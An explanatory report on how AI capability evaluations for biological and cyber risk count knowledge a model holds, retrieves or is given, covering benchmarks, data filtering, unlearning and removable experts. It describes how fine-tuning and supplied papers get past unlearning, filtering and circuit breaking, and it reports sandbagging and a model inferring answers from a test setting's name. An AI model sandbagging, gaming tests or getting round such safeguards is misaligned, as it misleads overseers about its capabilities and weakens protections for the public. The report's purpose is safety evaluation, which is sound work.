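# How capability evaluations should count information a model holds, can retrieve, or is given

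## The question, the terms and a worked example

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Some of these tests check for potential misuse by measuring whether a model could help a person with a seriously harmful task, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The results depend heavily on where the model gets the information for the task. It may have learned the information during training, find it with a web search, or read it in a document the user supplies. The same model can fail a set of questions in one of these conditions and pass in another, and people who work on AI safety disagree about which result shows the model's capability.

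Developers run such evaluations before they release a model, and they increasingly rely on outside groups as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that these groups often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had 18 days between its first access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report. Its findings still changed the product. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant, running without the separate filters that screen users' requests, refused only 2.1% of requests in one hazardous biology test. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. (With the full set of safeguards on, every variant had refused throughout.)

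A company can also hold a model back. Under an Amazon policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), senior leaders review the tests of a model's safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". More often the model is released with extra protections. The *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI's safety report for a 2025 product, says the company activated its biology safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Another option is to restrict who gets the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

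The methods are new. Most earlier biology benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions) graded a model's reply to a single query, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Anthropic then ran trials in which novices worked with a model over longer sessions, and the novices' gains contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity.

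### The terms

A washing machine that stops in mid-cycle and shows an error code will serve to explain most of the vocabulary.

*Held information* is what a model can produce from its weights alone, which are the numbers set during training. The owner asks about the code, and the model, with no search tool or documents, answers that such codes usually point to a blocked drain filter. *Retrieved information* is what the model finds during the task, through web search or a database. In this case, it looks up the machine's type number and reads the manufacturer's support page. *Given information* is text that a user or evaluator puts in the model's prompt, such as the relevant page of the manual, pasted in by the owner. Researchers compare the conditions by asking the same questions in a *closed-book* test, without a text that contains the answer, and then in an *open-book* test, with one.

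An *affordance* is a resource in a model's surroundings that it can use, such as a search tool or the ability to run code. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists such tools among the background conditions of a test, alongside the model's settings and its computing budget. On that view, a score describes a model together with its set-up, so a report that omits the set-up is incomplete.

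Developers can try to limit the information a model holds. *Data filtering* removes chosen subjects from the training text so that the model never learns them, and *unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Neither method affects information outside the model, such as the manual on the owner's shelf.

Other terms concern the person who uses the model. *Uplift* is how much better people do with the model than a comparable group does without it. If 100 owners attempt the repair with a model's help and 100 similar owners attempt it without, the uplift is the difference in the number of working machines. The *baseline* is the people, tools and information that the model's contribution is compared with. It could be an owner with a search engine, an owner with the printed manual, or a professional repairer. Zhang and colleagues used novices with ordinary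 internet access and no language models as their baseline. *Marginal risk* is the risk of harm that a model adds to the risk that exists without it. A model that recites a manual adds little risk if everyone already owns the manual.

Usage of the term "capability evaluation" varies. Carro and colleagues' definition excludes studies of an AI system's effects in real-world use, which typically involve human subjects. But developers consider uplift studies alongside tests of the model alone when they judge how dangerous a model is.

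*Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance. An owner who types "machine broken" will get less help than one who describes the noise, quotes the code and asks again when the first advice fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats its results as a lower bound because other prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability.

Refusals make elicitation harder, because a model that declines dangerous questions can score badly even when it holds the information needed to answer them. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting and *tacit knowledge*, which is practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing, such as hearing that a bearing is about to fail. Astra scored 63% under the original scoring and 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete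 answers as successes. The expert baseline was 80%, so whether Astra scored above or below it depended on how OpenAI counted these responses. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions from the count.

Evaluators often can't test the harmful task itself, for safety or legal reasons, so they use a *proxy task*, a harmless task that needs similar knowledge or skill. For example, OpenAI has models predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. The protein is not a threat, but OpenAI believes the same skill could support harmful design work.

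A *threshold* is a level of capability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Meeting a mark on a single test, such as the experts' 80%, is only one piece of evidence that a model has reached the threshold.

### One hundred laboratory questions

The following example and its numbers are invented. An evaluator writes 100 hard but harmless questions about everyday laboratory work, such as why a yeast culture stopped growing or why an instrument drifts after cleaning. Many of the answers depend on details in a specialist manual. The evaluator tests one model in three conditions and two comparable groups of people in one condition each. The groups' scores are averages.

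| Who answers, and with what | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 30 |
| The model with web search | 55 |
| The model with the right manual in the prompt | 80 |
| A person with web search | 40 |
| A person with web search and the model | 60 |

The gain from retrieval is 55 − 30 = 25 points. The gain from the manual is 80 − 30 = 50 points. The uplift to the person is 60 − 40 = 20 points, or a ratio of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5.

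The same ratio can describe very different gains in points, so it is hard to interpret without the starting score. A group that went from 4 correct answers to 6 would also show an uplift of 1.5 times, but it would have gained only 2 points and would still get nearly every question wrong.

The model's two gains can't simply be added to what it holds, either, because 30 + 25 + 50 comes to 105 answers on a test of 100. For at least five questions, the search tool and the manual must each have supplied an answer that the model lacked. Search found some of the manual's answers, either in the manual itself or elsewhere. The manual's 25-point lead over search therefore partly reflects how well the model searches, and a better search tool could shrink it without any change in the model.

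Chance also affects the results. With 100 questions, each of the model's scores has a margin of error of roughly eight to ten points either way. If the two groups' scores behaved like single runs of the test, a measured uplift of 20 points could reflect a true uplift of anywhere from about 6 to 34. Differences between people would add to that uncertainty, though having more participants would reduce it.

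If the evaluator had set the pass mark at 50 correct answers, the model would fail alone and pass with search. Either result is a defensible answer to whether the model can do this kind of work, but they are useful for different decisions.

The score of 30 is the one to use for judging whether data filtering or unlearning has worked, because both target held information. It also describes a model running offline for a user who has no useful documents. It is a poor guide to releasing a product with web search, because no user of that product gets the model without search. For that decision the developer needs the score of 55, and the 25-point gain gives a first estimate of how much switching search off for the subject could lower the score.

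The 80 applies to a user who already has the right document or knows which one to look for. It is the natural figure for a cautious developer about to release a model's weights publicly, because the developer can't control what people later put in the prompt and can't recall the weights. It also matters for programmes that give approved professionals a less restricted model, because professionals tend to own the manuals. It is probably too high an estimate for a typical novice, because finding the right manual is part of the work, and in this condition the evaluator has already done it.

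The uplift of 20 points measures how much access to this model changes what people can do. It is useful for decisions about marginal risk, and about whether a model's help is large enough to call for stronger safeguards. However, it depends on the baseline. A comparison group that had the manual from the start might have scored well above 40, leaving the model less to add. The uplift also depends on how skilfully the participants use the model. People with the model and a search engine reach 60, while the model with the manual reaches 80, so a user who thought of pasting in the manual might do much better than the average participant. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who had their help, which suggests that the novices were not using the models as effectively as possible.

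Those planning defences outside the model, such as health agencies, would want to know the 60 itself. If a project needed 90 correct answers to succeed, neither group would be close, whatever the uplift.

### Why the source of the information matters now

Few published results can be separated by source of information as neatly as the invented ones. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model has to predict how well variants of a harmless virus shell package their genetic contents. It is given 5,000 labelled examples, can search the web and run code, and can draw on what it learned in training. OpenAI reports a single score, 0.528 against a provisional mark of 0.600, which doesn't separate the contributions of the three sources.

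A test meant to measure a model's use of one source of information sometimes measures its use of another. In a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a known software flaw and the code that fixed it. Astra failed to build a working attack from these, but then recalled a different known flaw from its training and succeeded with that one. OpenAI concluded that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the results, and built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training information ends.

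Web search has made such problems common. Widely used chat assistants now have built-in search, so a closed-book score describes a product that few people use. The comparison group's tools have also changed. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their internet-only participants to use the plain "Web" tab in Google, because the ordinary results page can begin with an AI-written answer. In one of their tasks, the participants also received the key scientific paper, while the models tested alone had to find suitable literature, so a direct comparison of their scores reflects differences in access to information as well as skill.

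Some developers filter material on dangerous subjects out of the training data. How much this improves safety depends on whether the model can get the same knowledge from a search or a pasted document.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) includes the set-up in its description of cybersecurity danger, attributing Critical capability to GPT-6 Astra "with the right tools and access". The company's own experts let the model use the web, and it built working attacks on a current browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI also reports that Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested the model without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets differed too, so web access may not explain the difference in results.

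These differences make it hard to compare one company's model with another's. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies differing methods, baselines and reporting formats as an obstacle to oversight of biological risk. Comparison is harder still because developers define many of their safety commitments in terms of uplift, while much of their evidence comes from models tested alone. For example, OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats after the model passed the threshold on three of four question sets that it answered by itself. OpenAI adds that laboratory studies with people may change that conclusion.

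## Information held in the model's weights

Evaluators use closed-book questions to measure the information a model holds in its weights. The score is too high when the questions give away their own answers, and too low when the model has the information but doesn't produce it.

### WMDP and the longest answer

To check whether they have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, researchers usually start with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, is a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Ignorance* that experts wrote the questions on six topics, choosing material that relates to biological threats but is harmless in itself. The questions serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a model that knows little of the surrounding science is unlikely to know the dangerous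 parts.

Strong models now score so high on WMDP-Bio that they have little room to improve. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 83.2% for the unmodified open-weight model Qwen3.5. The benchmark is more useful for measuring how far a score falls after a developer filters the training data or applies unlearning. In principle, a model that has lost all the relevant knowledge should score 25%, the expected result of blind guessing.

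In practice, a test-taker who knows no biology can do much better than that. People who write multiple-choice questions tend to put more detail and more qualifications into the correct option, so it is often the longest. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. This is a serious problem for their own experiment, among others, because they trained their unfiltered comparison model only until it reached 50%. If filtering removed every fact about biology but left a preference for long answers, the model could still score 46%, and the filtering would appear to have failed.

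One of the two repairs to the test was to drop the questions that a model can guess from the choices alone. The tester shows a model the four options without the question. If it still picks the right one, the options probably contain a clue, and the tester removes the question. This shortens the test, but it also removes some sound questions, since a blind guess is right one time in four.

The other fix is to score each answer separately. The tester gives the model the question without the options, then calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. The options never appear side by side, so the model can't compare their lengths.

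Answer length can still affect the score, though, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If every token has a probability of 0.5, an answer of four tokens gets 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, and an answer of eight tokens gets 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. The shorter answer scores 16 times higher, although the model gave every token the same probability. Testers usually correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the two answers equal scores. The format also doesn't work for questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is false?", so O'Brien and colleagues use it with a verified subset of questions.

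### The Virology Capabilities Test

The questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are much harder to answer, and harder to get right by guessing. The test has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories, many about why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote the questions to be hard to answer by web search, so they focus on tacit knowledge and details that are rarely published. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous.

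Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A question with six statements has 64 possible selections, so a blind guess succeeds less than 2% of the time.

The expert baseline comes from 36 virologists, who averaged only 22.1% even though they could use the internet. (SecureBio's latest charts show 21.6%.) The scoring rule explains much of this low score, because a person must judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit for it. If every question had six statements and a person judged each one independently, someone who was right about 78% of statements would get only 22% of questions right. To get 61% of questions right, they would need to be right about 92% of statements. So a model that scores almost three times as high as the experts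 isn't three times as knowledgeable, although going from 22% of statements wrong to 8% is still a large improvement.

Scores on this test have risen steadily across OpenAI's 2026 models. The table gives SecureBio's results for the VCT and for World Class Bio, its set of 96 open-answer questions about knowledge that only a few specialists have.

| Model and month (2026) | VCT | World Class Bio |
|---|---|---|
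| GPT-5.5, pre-release, April | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | about 54% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | about 61% | lower than GPT-6 Astra |

GPT-5.5 already outscored every expert who had taken the VCT. Other companies' models score nearly as high or equally high. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a score of 57.4% for that model, and SecureBio places Claude Opus 5.5 beside GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its chart. All these scores are for models working alone, and models often score higher alone than novices do with their help.

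The World Class Bio column gives a reason not to treat the VCT as a general measure of biological knowledge. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about nine points higher on World Class Bio than the released version of GPT-5.5. Sol's successor then scored six points lower than Sol, although VCT scores rose both times. A developer who ran only one of the two tests could misjudge whether a new model knew more than the last one.

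Shortcuts seem to matter less on VCT than on WMDP-Bio. SecureBio built a second version, VCT-v2, to resist them better, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on it, compared with 57.8% on the original. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about the same on both. If the models had relied on clues in the wording, their scores should have fallen, unless the new questions were easier in other ways.

Refusals are a bigger source of confusion. OpenAI reports 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra on its own run of the VCT, and 63.11% when it counts refusals as correct. The gap implies that Astra declined or sidestepped about 7% of the questions. Leaving those questions out, as SecureBio does, would give about 60%. All three scores are far above the experts' score, so the choice of rule doesn't affect the conclusion here.

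How an evaluation scores refusals can matter a great deal when a model refuses often. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about selected human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 after correction for refusals, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions, and the few it answered may well have been easier than the rest. A model can also refuse a task and still reveal the information. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a set of protein-design tasks, the model sometimes declined and offered a harmless alternative, but included correct answers to the original task in its response.

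### The cost of a wrong answer

On the VCT, a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both score zero, though they are very different for someone relying on the model.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the difference with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One guesses on 24 of the remaining 40 and gets them all wrong, so 24 of its 84 answers are wrong. The other guesses on only two and gets both wrong, so two of its 62 answers are wrong. A test that counts only correct answers gives both models a score of 60.

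An expert might spot many of the 24 errors, but a novice usually can't, and one confident mistake in laboratory work can waste weeks. Held information is therefore less useful to a novice when the model guesses instead of saying it doesn't know, and a high VCT score may overstate how much such a model would help them. However, AA-Omniscience isn't a biosecurity test, and a model that often guesses about general facts may guess at a higher or lower rate about virology. World Class Bio partly measures this in biology, because its graders check each answer for things it must not contain.

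### Absent or suppressed

Suppose a model scores 25% on a version of WMDP-Bio with all the shortcuts removed. The knowledge may be *absent*, because the model never learned it, or *suppressed*, meaning the weights still encode it but later training keeps it out of the model's answers.

Refusal is the most obvious kind of suppression. Unlearning is a deeper kind, in which the model tries to answer but gets it wrong. Even then, the knowledge often remains in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 account by Jain and colleagues, according to which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text) typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's capabilities and leaves the capabilities in place.

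Whether suppressed knowledge matters depends on who controls the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can tolerate some suppressed knowledge because it can also screen users' requests and the model's replies. If it publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, so the closed-book score measured at release may soon be out of date.

Researchers usually measure relearning speed to tell whether a model never learned a subject or has suppressed knowledge of it. They fine-tune the model and record how quickly its score recovers. Asking more questions won't separate the two cases, since both models get them wrong. A model that never learned the subject has to learn it all from the new text, which takes a lot of text and many updates to the weights. A model with suppressed knowledge needs less of both because it only has to start showing what it already knows.

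The best evidence that unlearning suppresses knowledge comes from fine-tuning on unrelated data. Jin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Stickland, who found that ordinary fine-tuning of this kind restored knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. Text about other subjects can't teach a model biology, so the biology must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

O'Brien and colleagues report that people can consistently undo existing safeguards for open models within several hundred fine-tuning steps, where a step is one update to the weights. Their own models, trained on filtered text, resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. One would expect this result if filtering kept the models from learning the knowledge in the first place.

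Relearning speed is an imperfect test for hidden knowledge, because a capable model also learns new subjects quickly. The fair comparison is with a similar model that never saw the material, but someone has to train that model from scratch, at considerable cost. O'Brien and colleagues have published models trained this way, partly so that others can use them to study unlearning. Slow recovery is evidence only about the methods the researchers tried, and someone else may find a faster one.

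A model might also hide what it knows by deliberately doing badly when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without detection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the newer model did slightly worse on the biology tests for OpenAI's High threshold. He worries about sandbagging there, mostly because he worries about it in general. There is no direct evidence of sandbagging in those tests, but a small drop in a closed-book score is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it would be for a model that couldn't sandbag.

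### Filtering tokens and removing experts

Work in 2026 has tried to keep selected knowledge out of a model with less damage to the rest of what it knows. One difficulty with filtering training data is that the usual filters keep or drop whole documents, while a long, useful article may contain only two sentences that a developer would rather leave out. Models can learn even from short fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

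Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens in the training text. They label every token with a small classifier, then either keep the unwanted tokens in the text without training the model to predict them or replace them with a blank marker. Their models were too small to show any dangerous capability, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related biology.

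They measure the effect as a slowdown in compute, the amount of calculation used in training. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times. The filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30 times.

Text prediction measures knowledge only indirectly, so Rathi and Radford also gave the models medical exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. The models with token filtering gave correct free-form answers to consumers' health questions about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. They were also ten times more resistant to deliberate fine-tuning than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

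Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. For medicine, this is evidence against the objection that a model may need to know something about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. A larger uncertainty is whether filtering would work as well on much bigger models. It became more effective as their models grew, over a hundredfold range of training compute, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. Larger models might be better at piecing a subject together from whatever the classifier misses.

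Filtering also requires a developer to train a new model from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead start from a finished model and try to move the hazardous knowledge into parts that they can remove. Their method, REX, works on *mixture-of-experts* models, in which much of the network consists of separate blocks called experts. A component called the router chooses a few experts to process each token.

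REX first finds the experts that activate more on hazardous text than on general text, and adds copies of them to the model. Training then continues on both kinds of text, but hazardous text can change only the new experts and general text can change only the original ones. General text is also processed with the new experts switched off, so the original experts learn to work without them. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts fades because training no longer reinforces it, while the router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies light unlearning to what remains. Approved researchers can have the complete model, and the public gets the version without the new experts.

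On Qwen3.5, removing the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by less than 3 points. The best of the nine unlearning methods in the comparison had lowered WMDP-Bio to 44.1%, but 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. With REX, the same fine-tuning raised the score from 32.4% to 42.8%.

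The last figure, 42.8%, is hard to interpret because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the unrepaired benchmark. The model's score might reflect some surviving biology knowledge or just a tendency to pick long options. A more important reason for caution is that, in Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the removable experts for fine-tuning and cuts them out again before release. During fine-tuning, those experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that the remaining weights would otherwise learn. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so any new training acts on the remaining weights directly. The result seems to show that a developer can finish training a model without bringing the hazardous knowledge back, but it is weaker evidence about what happens after the weights are public.

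### Questions with unpublished answers

A high score on any of these tests doesn't show whether the model understood the science or had seen the answer in its training text. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a forum post about a 2025 paper, criticizes most benchmarks for still measuring what models know instead of what they can do. One remedy is to ask about things nobody has published, so that the model has to work out the answer instead of recalling it or finding it on the web.

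OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench does this with laboratory procedures. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves, and anyone who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to significantly change at least several steps. They wrote three questions about each protocol, 156 in all, by introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. The model has to write in its own words what went wrong and how to fix it. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and OpenAI compares models with their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. OpenAI reports 48.44% for GPT-6 Astra, or 63.46% with refusals counted as successes.

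OpenAI also runs a similar test, ProtocolQA, with 108 questions about well-known published protocols. Astra scored 41.36%, well below the experts' 54%. If the model had relied mainly on memory, it should have done better relative to the experts on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, but it did worse. The comparison is rough because each baseline came from a different, small group of scientists. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of the second and third best. Still, memory alone is a poor explanation for Astra's result on TroubleshootingBench.

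The high score suggests that the model can apply general knowledge of laboratory methods to a case it has never seen, which a recall test can't show. A novice with a failed experiment would need this ability, since nobody has written a paper about that particular failure. However, the description of the case is information the model is given. An experienced scientist chose which details to include, and a novice might leave out the one that matters.

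OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to separate strong models, and is considering retiring it. But the company used it again in October, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

In OpenAI's newer tests, the model predicts unpublished experimental results. In the protein test, it sees laboratory measurements for about half of 411 small changes to the protein and predicts the rest. Scientists have already studied some of these changes, so OpenAI excludes the well-known ones from the scored half. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always naming the average. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, below the provisional mark of 0.60. It also fell short on the two other new tests that use unpublished data, even though it can beat most experts at diagnosing a failed procedure.

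Keeping the data private doesn't remove every shortcut. In an older protein test with private data, OpenAI gave the model five candidates and didn't tell it how many worked. The answer was always one, and some interim versions of the model inferred this from the name of a software setting, which contained "single_true". OpenAI has retired that test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) introduces Bio-Probe, a more direct test of prediction (description quoted in Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics, from work they had done in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. The model reads a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

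Good forecasts on Bio-Probe would mean a model could help a researcher decide which experiments are worth running. A model could know every published fact in a field and still be bad at this. SecureBio saw a hint of the skill in GPT-5.5. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished study.

Bio-Probe is small, though, and OpenAI calls it exploratory. If each forecast counted as right or wrong, the margin of error on 21 results would be about 20 percentage points either way. Researchers also tend to test hypotheses they expect to hold up. If most of the 21 did, a model that always answered "probably" would score well, so evaluators need to compare the tested model's forecasts with that baseline.

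OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards removed, would come up with new threats in response to brief, open-ended prompts. This model scored about 61% on the VCT, but the experts judged it weak at this task and reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative or novel ways.

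## Information given to the model in the prompt

Data filtering and unlearning change the information a model holds, but a user can paste the missing information into the prompt. *Deep Ignorance*, the data-filtering study whose models resisted long fine-tuning, tests the effect of this most directly.

### Closed-book and open-book results in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only how the training text was filtered. Every model processed 500 billion tokens of general web text, then 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more instructional and specialist material. Any difference in what the models know is therefore probably due to the filtering.

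The filter has two steps. Software first checks each document against a list of about 6,000 technical terms. Around 90% of documents contain fewer than two of them and pass immediately. The rest go to a small classifier, which decides whether to keep them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. A "strong" version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A "weak" version does the same in the main stage but uses the classifier in the final stage.

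The table gives the closed-book results. The two biology columns use the repaired versions of WMDP-Bio, on which blind guessing would score about 25%.

| Training text | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

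The filtered models score at about chance when answers are scored separately. They do better than chance on multiple choice, perhaps because some clues survived the repair or because knowing ordinary biology helps them rule out wrong options. Their general knowledge hardly changed.

The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge either, though. If it guessed blindly whenever it hadn't learned the answer, a score of 36.3% means it had learned about 15% of the answers, since 15% plus a quarter of the remaining 85% is roughly 36%. So the experiment shows that filtering can keep a small amount of specialist knowledge out of a weak model, but not how filtering would work on a model that would otherwise have learned most of the subject.

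For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on biology related to biological threats. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. Each model then took the test without the abstracts (closed-book) and with the relevant abstract in the prompt (open-book).

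The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Filtering had kept the facts out of the model without removing its ability to read about them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because the best answers may draw on both what a model holds and what it reads.

A different safeguard, *circuit breaking*, did work against supplied text. It is extra training for a finished model that alters the model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) when the text is hazardous and preserves them when it is harmless. This disrupts the model's processing whenever the hazardous subject comes up, even if the user has supplied the answer. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the open-book questions.

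But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every combination of safeguards failed. Circuit breaking can therefore help a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, but once the weights are public, a user can get past both filtering and circuit breaking by fine-tuning the model and giving it the right papers.

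O'Brien and colleagues see this weakness of filtering as an advantage for companies that keep their weights private. A company could offer everyone the same filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive texts only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Jin and colleagues' method of removable experts serves a similar purpose, but a database should be easier to inspect, correct and withdraw than a set of weights.

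The proposal is untested, and an untrusted user who already has one of the papers can get around it by pasting the paper into the prompt. The filtered model will read that copy as well as it reads the company's. The database therefore protects only texts that are hard to get elsewhere, unless the company also screens what users paste.

### Whether a prompt can restore what training removed

The open-book result fits an argument that Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a year earlier. In *UnUnlearning* (2024), they argue that removing knowledge from a model doesn't remove its ability to use that knowledge, because a user can supply it again.

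In their example, a model knows six features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose the developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, so a user can restore the ability by writing that a tiger, or an animal with an invented name, is a big, striped cat.

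Let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, and X̂ the inputs that the developer wants M̂ to fail on. The claim is that some prompt makes M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂), so the unlearned model behaves much like the original. Better unlearning wouldn't solve this, because at best it would produce a model equivalent to one that never saw the material, and that model could read the user's definition too. The argument therefore also applies to data filtering.

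Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and responses. They don't expect those filters to be perfect, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, and a refusal can reveal to the user which information matters.

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments. Its conclusion holds in a particular case only if someone has the text, the model can use it, and the text is enough for the task.

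The text is easy to get in the tiger example, since anyone can write the definition. It was just as easy to get in the open-book test because the evaluators picked the right abstract for every question, whereas a real user has to find the right papers first. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to a search tool with perfect retrieval, which never returns a misleading or contradictory document.

Users can't practically get round this by pasting in everything. The study's fine-tuning experiments used a collection of 24,453 papers, and two passes through it total about 305 million tokens, so the average paper is about 6,200 tokens long. A model that accepts a million tokens at once could take about 160 of these papers, less than 1% of the collection. An expert who knows which paper to use needs to paste in only that one. A prompt also can't supply tacit knowledge that nobody has written down.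 The argument is therefore stronger for published facts and expert users than for novices trying to learn a practical skill.

Whether the model can use text in the prompt depends on how the developer removed the knowledge. Filtering left this ability almost intact, but unlearning often damages it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) found this with six unlearning methods. The researchers started from models trained on profiles of fictitious authors, which no model could have seen elsewhere. They made the models unlearn 5% of the material, then asked about the forgotten authors with and without the relevant facts in the prompt.

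On Gemma-2B-IT, the smaller of the two models tested, all six methods made the answers worse by 15.5% to 100%, even when the prompt contained the facts. The table shows three of the methods on that model, before and after Peng and colleagues changed the training. Another AI model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| Unlearning method | Without the facts | With the facts | Without the facts, after the change | With the facts, after the change |
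|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

Of the unlearning methods compared, RMU removed the most knowledge and left the model least able to use facts supplied in the prompt. In one example, the prompt stated an author's full name and asked for it, and the model replied with repeated word fragments.

The training objective explains why this can happen. Many unlearning methods minimise a quantity of the form

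−λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r

where L_f is the model's error on the material to forget, L_r is its error on the material to keep, and the two λ values set how much each counts. Because of the minus sign, training rewards errors about the forgotten material. Nothing in the formula tells the model to stop making those errors when the prompt contains the answer.

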